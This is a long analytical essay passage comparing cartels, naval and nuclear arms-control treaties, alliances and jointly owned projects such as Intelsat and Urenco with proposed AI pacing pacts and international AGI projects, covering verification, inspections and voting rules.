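Frontier AI development has several features that helped cartels last. A few large companies do most of the work, and building a frontier model costs so much that most firms cannot try. The leading labs deal with each other repeatedly, and the standards body that three of them are planning could collect information and settle disputes, as a trade association does. Labs in a pacing pact with government approval could also meet and keep records openly, as the Japanese export cartels did.

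But the barrier to entry is uncertain. The planned body will probably not cover every developer at first, and the cartels in vitamins B1, B2 and B6 ended mainly because Chinese producers outside them increased their exports. About a third of the 81 convicted cartels tried to exclude competitors, for instance by refusing to license technology. AI labs could do the same by publishing less of their research, but that would not stop a well-funded rival from making the same discoveries.

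Compensation would be difficult too. A vitamin maker that sold too much could buy vitamins from the others, but a lab that trained too capable a model could not give the capability back. It could share the model with the labs that kept the pact, or give them computing power. Sharing the model would restore the balance between the members but also spread the capability the pact was supposed to delay. For the same reason, any computing power it gave them would need limits on its use.

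Most of the 81 cartels sold intermediate goods such as chemicals and steel, whose makers could define a quota in tonnes. AI methods change much faster, so a limit that seems fair in January may favour one lab by June. The members would then have to bargain again, and failed bargaining has ended many cartels. A lab that has to keep attracting investors to pay for its computers may also be unable to wait for the benefits of restraint, even if its managers believe in them.

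Successful cartels also had time to learn from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for about ten years with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894, and the stronger one they set up in 1906 lasted fifty years. AI labs may not get as many attempts, because a failed pacing pact could leave one lab far ahead or lead to an accident that nobody can undo, while a failed price agreement costs its members some profit.

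A working cartel raises its members' profits almost immediately, which gives them a reason to repair it after a breakdown. Members of a pacing pact would instead give up income now to avoid a danger they might never see. They would have less reason than the railroads had to return to the agreement after a breach, unless they considered the danger large or the pact also protected their profits.

If the labs merged instead, the history of American sugar would be only partly reassuring. Over 35 years, the leading sugar company lost its dominance because rivals could build refineries and sell the same product. An AI monopolist whose systems were improving themselves might move further ahead each year, and its rivals might never get the time to catch up that the other refiners had.

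## Arms-control treaties that held and treaties that broke down

An arms-control treaty, like a cartel, usually has to be self-enforcing. But its stakes are closer to those of an AI race, because a government that misjudges a rival may lose a war rather than profit.

### The naval treaties of 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

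| Country | Capital ships, total tons | Number of ships at 35,000 tons each | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

At first the treaty was close to self-enforcing, because Japan benefited from keeping it. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on their islands in the western Pacific. Without those fortifications, an American fleet would have to fight Japan far from any strong base. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also believed that Japan would do even worse in an unlimited race against a much richer country.

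The naval treaty had no inspectors, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that it didn't need them. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. A navy could exceed the tonnage limits slightly without anyone noticing, but governments thought such small violations hardly mattered.

The treaty's biggest gap was that it did not limit the number of cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the navies were soon competing to build cruisers of exactly the maximum size. In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the limits, while France and Italy declined to attend. The talks failed after six weeks, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. Any simple limit would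 have favoured one of the two navies, and this was the obstacle, rather than fear that the other side would cheat.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap for three of the five countries. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and an equal tonnage of submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits because they disagreed over whether Italy should have parity.

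These better terms did not satisfy the Fleet Faction, a group of Japanese officers who wanted a navy as large as the American one. Over the next few years they became more powerful than the Treaty Faction, which had supported the limits. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another conference in London when the other countries refused it parity. The limits expired at the end of that year.

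The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936, which limited the size of individual ships but not of fleets. Two years later they raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons because they suspected that Japan was building ships above the old limit. The *Yamato*, which Japan began in 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons. Foreign intelligence services knew that Japan was building battleships, but they badly underestimated the *Yamato*'s size and could not tell how powerful the ships would be.

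Coe and Vaynman point out that under the naval treaties, the great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade, even as they continued to build other weapons. The treaties are often seen as a failure because they prevented neither an arms race nor another world war. They also may not account for all fourteen years of restraint, since governments short of money might have cancelled some battleships anyway. But without a treaty, each government would have had to cut its programme without knowing whether the others would do the same.

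The treaties gave the governments time to settle their rivalry in East Asia, but the governments did not use it. A pacing pact could fail in the same way if the labs kept to it for years while safety research made little progress.

### The end of the INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001, when the right to inspect expired.

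In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and replied that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. By then neither country had the right to inspections that might have helped settle the dispute. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

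Russia's alleged cheating was the official reason for the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, but President Trump had also complained about China, which had never signed the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned. Cheating alone does not easily explain the withdrawal, because the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after making its accusation. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is often slow to respond to violations because it wants to protect negotiations. If so, a treaty may last partly because its members are reluctant to admit that it has failed. But a state may also have good reason to tolerate a violation if it still benefits from the rest of the agreement, as members of many cartels did.

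### New START and what followed

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of its newer systems. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that critics pointed out these omissions when the two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021.

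Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and President Putin said it could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sharing the data the treaty required, yet both sides said they were still keeping to the limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports.

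New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Trump turned him down. Trump called the treaty a bad deal that Russia was violating, and he wanted a new one that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

It is hard to see what limits the United States, Russia and China would all accept. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 warheads each. An equal limit at that level would let China expand its arsenal to more than six times its current size, while an equal limit at China's level would require the other two to give up about 85% of their warheads. A fixed ratio like the one in the Washington Treaty would keep China in third place, a position Japan eventually refused to accept. Russia says Britain and France should be included if China is, which would bring the number of parties to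 five.

After New START expired, there were reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The Kremlin said it could hardly imagine an informal extension. By August there was no dialogue between the American and Russian governments, according to a source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In October Trump said that talks with Russia and China were continuing, Kommersant reported in *Трамп*. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) states that as of December there were still no negotiations with either country.

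The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits or timetable, and Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be a sign of progress, but Trump said China had asked for a cut of 2,000 American weapons in return for stopping its own expansion, so China may have just moved the demand into private talks.

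### Cheating, technology and outsiders

| Treaty | Cheating | Technical change and gaps | Countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Some ships exceeded the tonnage limits, but this did not end the treaties | Rivalry shifted from battleships to cruisers | Germany rearmed outside the treaties, but Japan had already given notice |
| INF Treaty | The official American reason for leaving, which Russia disputed | Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal | China could build the banned missiles |
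| New START | Russia stopped inspections and data sharing, but said it kept the limits | Some new Russian weapons were not covered | China's growing arsenal was a main American objection |

Governments left these three treaties openly or let them expire when the terms no longer suited them. None ended because one side had secretly built up a decisive advantage. This resembles the history of cartels, where failed bargaining often did more damage than secret cheating. Technical change contributed by moving the rivalry into weapons that a treaty did not cover, but it was not clearly the main cause in any of the three cases.

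China's role in two of the endings also fits the argument in Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An agreement with this purpose loses much of its value once a third power becomes strong enough to threaten that dominance.

Three cases are too few to show how often treaties fail, especially since two of them involve the same pair of countries. They are also well known because governments signed them. Fear of cheating may have prevented many other treaties, including those that would have needed the most trust. A list of signed treaties leaves these out, along with proposals that were never adopted, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

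A treaty that collapses may still have been useful. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union probably kept their arms race from getting worse. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows how many weapons the two countries would have built without the agreements.

### An unequal treaty that has lasted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. The treaty allows five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. The others promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This is a much more unequal bargain than the one Japan accepted in 1922, but members agreed in 1995 to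 extend it indefinitely.

In return, the non-nuclear states received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb. That assurance may be the most valuable part of the bargain for a country that wants nuclear weapons only if its neighbours have them. Some members that could probably build weapons, such as Germany and Japan, also rely on American protection.

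The nuclear powers have only partly kept their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to pursue disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But some nuclear powers are now expanding their arsenals, and the treaty's review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the chair of the 2026 conference called a third failure "disastrous", but that members still expressed general support for the treaty. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of these conferences became deadlocked over a single regional issue. If so, the failures do not show that members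 have rejected the treaty as a whole.

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have nuclear weapons. Iraq secretly worked on a bomb while it was a member, before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 there might be by the 1970s.

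The NPT does not account for all of that difference. Many countries did not want to build nuclear weapons, and those were the easiest to recruit. The large environmental treaties that survived in Barrett's models likewise added little to what countries would have done anyway. But even a country that does not want the bomb might change its mind if its neighbours seemed to be building one, and inspections make such a change less likely.

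### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections often fail to solve the problem of cheating because those strong enough to reveal it may also reveal military secrets. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first state will keep a deal if

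d(p + m(1 − p))S ≥ dpG − k.

Here d is the discount factor, p is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, and m is the chance that the monitoring state detects a failed attempt. A successful attempt always becomes known. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance and withdraw after cheating, G is what the cheater gains from new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

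Suppose d is 0.95, S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the other state has to detect at least 14% of failed attempts. If faster arming raises the chance of success to 20%, it has to detect at least 34%.

Satellites and spies may provide enough information on their own, as they did for battleships. If they don't, the two states need inspections. Inspections also put an upper limit on m, because beyond some point the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections can detect 25% of failed attempts. A deal is then possible if the minimum is 14%, but not if it is 34%.

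In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspecting state would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. They show in an appendix that the model's results also hold when both states can arm.

### How well the theory fits the cases

The theory explains why the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so any limit would have required intrusive inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

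The theory also explains some changes over time. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after spy satellites had made missile silos easy to count. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller and mobile, so satellites alone were not enough to count them. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty protected key installations, and at one production site the inspectors used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

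In Iraq, the two sides never found such a compromise. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A state that is keeping its promises may therefore still refuse inspections because it fears what else the inspectors will find.

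The NPT fits fairly well too. Producing the material for a bomb usually requires large, slow and fairly recognisable plants, which inspectors can visit without seeing military bases. Turning the material into a weapon is easier to hide, and checking for that would take much more intrusive inspections. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military sites.

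Recent events in Iran show why a state might fear openness. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, and Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, as Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports. Other countries may conclude that accepting inspections will not protect them. The attacks do not prove that the United States and Israel used information from inspections, since they could have found the sites in other ways.

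New START fits the theory only in part. The theory would predict Putin's reason for keeping American inspectors out in 2023, when the United States was helping Ukraine fight Russia. Yet both sides said they kept the limits for another three years without inspections, perhaps because satellites could still detect a large build-up. The treaty then expired largely because of China, which a two-state model leaves out. The theory also doesn't explain why Japan abandoned limits that the other powers could verify, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to political change in Japan.

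The theory is therefore better at explaining which deals states can make than how long they last. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of why adversaries decide to negotiate at all comes first. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three historical settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the settings important, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspections caused that spending.

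### From warships to AI models

Like battleships, data centres are large, slow to build and hard to hide, so a treaty limiting their number might need few inspections. A limit on training would need many more, because the same chips also serve customers. In this respect AI is closer to the aircraft industry of the 1930s, which the great powers never managed to limit. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons.

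States could avoid this problem by limiting civilian uses as well. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have removed the need to distinguish tractor factories from tank factories. Such a ban would have enormously damaged the civilian economy. Similarly, a cap on all advanced chips would be easier to check than a cap on training, but it would also restrict medical research, software and every other use of AI.

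Labs could also break an agreement faster than navies could. A battleship took about three years to build, so a rival that discovered one after six months still had time to respond. A lab that already has the chips can start a secret training run without building anything. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this raises p and requires better monitoring. Japan's two years' notice of withdrawal gave the other navies time to prepare, but a lab might release several generations of models during the same notice period.

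The conflict between transparency and security may also be worse for AI. Someone with access to a lab might copy a model or learn how to train one, whereas an inspector cannot steal a battleship. A government might use what it learned about a rival's data centres to plan the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent. A lab that is keeping a pact might still refuse inspections if it had exaggerated its progress to investors, much as Britain wanted to hide its empty stocks.

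The INF sensor suggests a way round this problem. Chips could similarly record only their total computation, and independent inspectors could report only whether a lab had complied. But the lab would have to trust that the chips and inspectors passed on nothing else, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason to doubt this.

A small number of parties could help an AI treaty last. If the United States and China are the only countries with frontier labs, a treaty between them would have only two parties, as New START did. But China's effect on the INF Treaty and New START suggests that such a treaty would also need a way to admit or restrain a third country before that country caught up.

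The comparison is less direct because private companies develop AI. Shipyards built battleships only when governments ordered them, so a government could stop by cancelling its orders. AI labs develop models to sell, so a government that signed a treaty would still have to make its companies comply. It would at least have courts and inspectors to do so, which states lack in dealing with each other. Inspecting commercial data centres might also be less threatening than inspecting military bases, unless the armed forces used the same data centres.

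The NPT offers one model for countries that have no frontier labs. They could agree not to build the most dangerous systems in return for access to safer ones and a share of the benefits. But peaceful nuclear technology can also help a country build weapons. India, which never joined the NPT, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to a capable AI model might similarly help a country develop its own, unless the supplier kept control of the model and could cut off access.

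## Alliances and jointly owned projects

Under an arms-control treaty, rivals agree to limit their weapons. Allies promise to help each other, and the owners of a joint project pool money, staff and secrets. Mutual help and shared resources give each partner something to lose if the arrangement ends, but they can also leave a weak partner dependent on a strong one.

### How often allies keep their promises

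*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time when war came. Two studies from the 1980s had put the figure at about 25%. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains that the older studies measured only whether a state had joined its ally's war, even though some of those states had promised only neutrality or consultation.

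The 75% figure describes the period before 1945. When Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the data to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), the figure fell to 50%. Storm notes that, by their measure, the United States has not honoured a single commitment since 1945, yet most of its alliances have survived.

Storm argues that such figures can make alliances look less reliable than they are, because an alliance enters the data only when a war tests it. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are not. Attackers can roughly tell which are which, so they test 8 of the reliable alliances and 16 of the unreliable ones. Allies would then keep their promises in only 8 of 24 wars, even though 80% of all alliances are reliable. The measure also counts a promise as kept only if the ally enters the war. It would not count what the United States did in the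 Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when it escorted Taiwanese supply ships but did not fight China.

### What ends an alliance early

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced what happened to 304 alliances between pairs of states, all signed between 1816 and 1989.

| What happened to the alliance | Number |
|---|---|
| A member violated it or abandoned it early | 105 |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 |
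| It expired on schedule | 47 |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 |
| It was still in force in 2001, or a new treaty continued the same obligations | 44 |

The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average. Those that expired on schedule were the shortest on average, so a short alliance has not necessarily failed.

Leeds and Savun compared each year of an alliance with the year its members signed it. If either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10%, the risk that the alliance would end early was 88% higher. A change in either member's political institutions raised the risk by 53%. For example, an alliance with a 5% chance of ending early each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly risk is 88% higher, that chance falls to 37%.

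A fall in outside threats raised the risk by 62%, though this result depends on how large a fall has to be to count. A new alliance with an outsider raised it by 226%, but Leeds and Savun think this figure is probably misleading, since a state that already wants to leave may look for a new partner first. The published version of their study, *Terminating Alliances*, also reports that changes in power, political institutions and outside alliances make members more likely to break their commitments.

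The risk of violation was 55% lower when the members were democracies, 59% lower when a major power had allied with a minor one, and 62% lower when the agreement also covered non-military matters. Alliances with a fixed term or agreed exit conditions were much more likely to end in renegotiation. Formal ratification made no difference to violations, and alliances with close military coordination in peacetime were violated more often. Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation for this last finding.

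Changes of government affect alliances less in democracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when different social groups came to support the leadership, but democracies were not.

These results are a warning for a joint AI project, because it is meant to create a technology that could change its members' relative power by far more than 10%. The result for unequal partners is more encouraging, but one explanation is that the weaker ally provides something the stronger one still wants. A partner in a technical project may lose that advantage once it has shared what it knows.

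### The British–American atomic partnership

British scientists lost such an advantage during the Second World War. In 1941 they were ahead of the Americans in atomic research. President Roosevelt suggested a joint project that October, but the British did not take up the offer, partly because they had doubts about American security. By 1943 the American project was much larger than the British one, and Britain needed access to it.

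Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec in August 1943. Under its terms, neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to share information with third parties (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but the committee would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of large plants. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

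In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this promise and had to ask the British for one.

President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but soon disagreed about what that meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, summarises the dispute. British prime minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to help with its plants. Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science. American officials also feared that plutonium plants in Britain would be exposed in another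 war, and that a new agreement might upset United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy.

In August 1946 the McMahon Act ended technical cooperation by restricting the release of atomic information. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted, because it was still secret.

Britain still had uranium that the United States wanted. The two countries were splitting new ore equally, so it piled up unused in Britain while the American programme did not have enough. In January 1948 they made a new arrangement under which, Arneson reports, the United States obtained most of the ore and Britain received information in nine areas, though less than it wanted. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb.

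Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Britain tested one in 1952 and successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957. In July 1958 the United States agreed to resume close cooperation on nuclear weapons, under a treaty that is still in force. The timing suggests Britain regained American cooperation by showing it could build these weapons alone. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which gave the Americans another reason to want stronger allies.

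The wartime partnership therefore broke up into separate national projects. The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Leeds and Savun's results fit the case only in part. American power had grown and the common enemy was gone, but both partners were democracies, which should have made a violation less likely. Both had new leaders, but neither had changed its political institutions. The agreement probably failed in large part because it was secret, and Congress could not take account of a promise it did not know about.

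### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations talks that worried American officials concerned a much more ambitious form of joint ownership. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and controls set up later.

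In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the authority never came into existence and an open arms race followed.

Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Some blame its terms, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and factories and give up its own project while the Americans still had their bombs. Others think the terms hardly mattered, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and already had spies inside the American project. Still others think American leaders wanted to keep their monopoly and made demands, especially about the veto, that they could expect Stalin to reject.

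More than one of these explanations may be right. Even if both governments had been sincere, the order of the steps would have been a problem, because the side that moved first would have had to trust the other for years. Inspectors able to find a secret bomb project would also have seen much of the Soviet Union's military industry. The same conflict between openness and security has limited other arms-control treaties. An AI leader that offered to share control only after everyone else had stopped training would probably face the same objections.

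### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global system of communications satellites alone. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that it chose to share ownership largely to win goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and decided to negotiate.

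The interim agreements of 1964 gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1%. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree.

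If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the additional requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan could then help the United States overcome European opposition. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's members invested capital, earned returns on it and had free access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites. The United States had secured a quick start on terms that favoured it by promising to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and created a procedure for members to set up separate systems.

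Intelsat, which its members owned jointly, had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, but it remained small. Stronger competition came from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat could not charge rich countries less than poor ones, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win goodwill. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, leaving it to compete in an open market.

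MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a proof of concept for sharing a technology with both commercial and strategic value. Intelsat is a useful model for voting rules but weaker evidence on whether such a project would last. The United States could accept losing votes because a smaller share of Intelsat did not threaten its security, and its armed forces had their own satellites. A country on the verge of AGI would be giving up much more. An AI project's rivals also might not have decades to catch up, as Intelsat's did.

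### Airbus and Urenco

Weaker countries can also pool resources to compete with a leader. French and German manufacturers formed the Airbus consortium in 1970 to compete with the American aircraft industry. A Spanish company soon joined, and a British one followed in 1979. Each partner built different parts of the aircraft and owned a share of the consortium. The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000, and Airbus became a single company the next year. The British partner kept 20% until 2006.

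The Airbus consortium became a single company. Airbus and Boeing, which absorbed its main American rival in 1997, make most of the world's large airliners, so the market is neither a monopoly nor an open competition. A partnership can therefore become more centralised and still keep one firm from taking over the wider market.

Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, still has several owners. It grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany to develop enrichment centrifuges. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies share the rest. The owners discussed selling it in the 2010s but did not. Enrichment can also produce material for bombs, which may be why the governments want to keep control over who gets the technology. Urenco competes with a few other suppliers, including a Russian state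 company, so it is neither a monopolist nor part of an open competition.

Urenco's owners have stayed together, but the company has not kept all its technology secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's report worries that a multinational AGI project could hardly stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. The Urenco leak supports this concern, although national projects also leak.

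### A jointly owned AGI project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a work-in-progress note by William MacAskill, adapts the Intelsat model to AI and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members could train very large models outside the project only with its approval.

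| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies could not vote. The United States would therefore have enough votes to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The note's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

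The omission could be serious. Only 77% of the equity could carry votes if the last 23% were unsold or if companies bought all of it. If the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would then hold 52 of those 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and could make every major decision alone. With the additional condition, it would need the agreement of at least five other founders.

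Like the first Intelsat agreement, the arrangement would be temporary. The members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues elsewhere that people could design better institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. It also recommends fixing each country's votes in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could use AGI to create vast numbers of digital citizens and outvote the others.

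Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a fixed term were more likely to end in renegotiation, which gives some support to a time limit. But the United States renegotiated Intelsat while it still needed other countries' ground stations and goodwill. After AGI, the strongest member might need nothing from its partners. The weaker members would have more bargaining power if they settled the most important terms before AGI, though those terms might turn out to be less wise than ones negotiated later.

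MacAskill only tentatively prefers such a project to the alternatives, and he has become less sure of it since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely both that self-improving AI would bring only a modest acceleration and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems safe.

### One shared project for pre-training

Davidson has suggested a narrower form of centralisation. One western project would do all the pre-training, test the models for catastrophic risks and do any further training those tasks required. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and compete for customers.

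No other western project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so western companies would have no reason to race at that stage. The project could not sell services, charge customers monopoly prices or use the profits for lobbying. Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed on whether these limits on its power would hold.

The companies would depend completely on the project that supplies them, much as Britain depended on the United States after 1943. Competition between the companies could keep prices down, but none of them would have a substitute if the project withheld its best model.

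### Exit, seizure and rivals outside

Both plans have to survive an attempt by the strongest member to leave. In the international project, the other founders could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. Forethought also lists what the United States would gain by staying, including shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders would therefore have more leverage than Britain had in 1947, when its leverage came mainly from uranium. But withholding new equipment would do little at first to a country that already has enough chips. The threat may therefore be weakest just before AGI, when leaving is most tempting.

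In Davidson's plan, the strongest company could not easily leave, because it would have no pre-trained model of its own and the rules would forbid it from making one. Its best option might be to lobby the government to change the rules, and the plan would then last only as long as the government resisted.

The host state might also seize the project. Forethought proposes to keep half of the computing power outside the United States and to give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders. These safeguards would make a seizure harder, but the American half of the computing power might be enough for the US government to run the project alone if it also obtained a working copy of the model. It could try to disable the kill switches before the seizure. If one founder could use the switches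 alone, a single hostile or infiltrated government could stop the whole project.

Private ownership would not remove this danger. Forethought expects that if a private company came close to AGI, a government would step in and hastily set up its own project without foreign partners.

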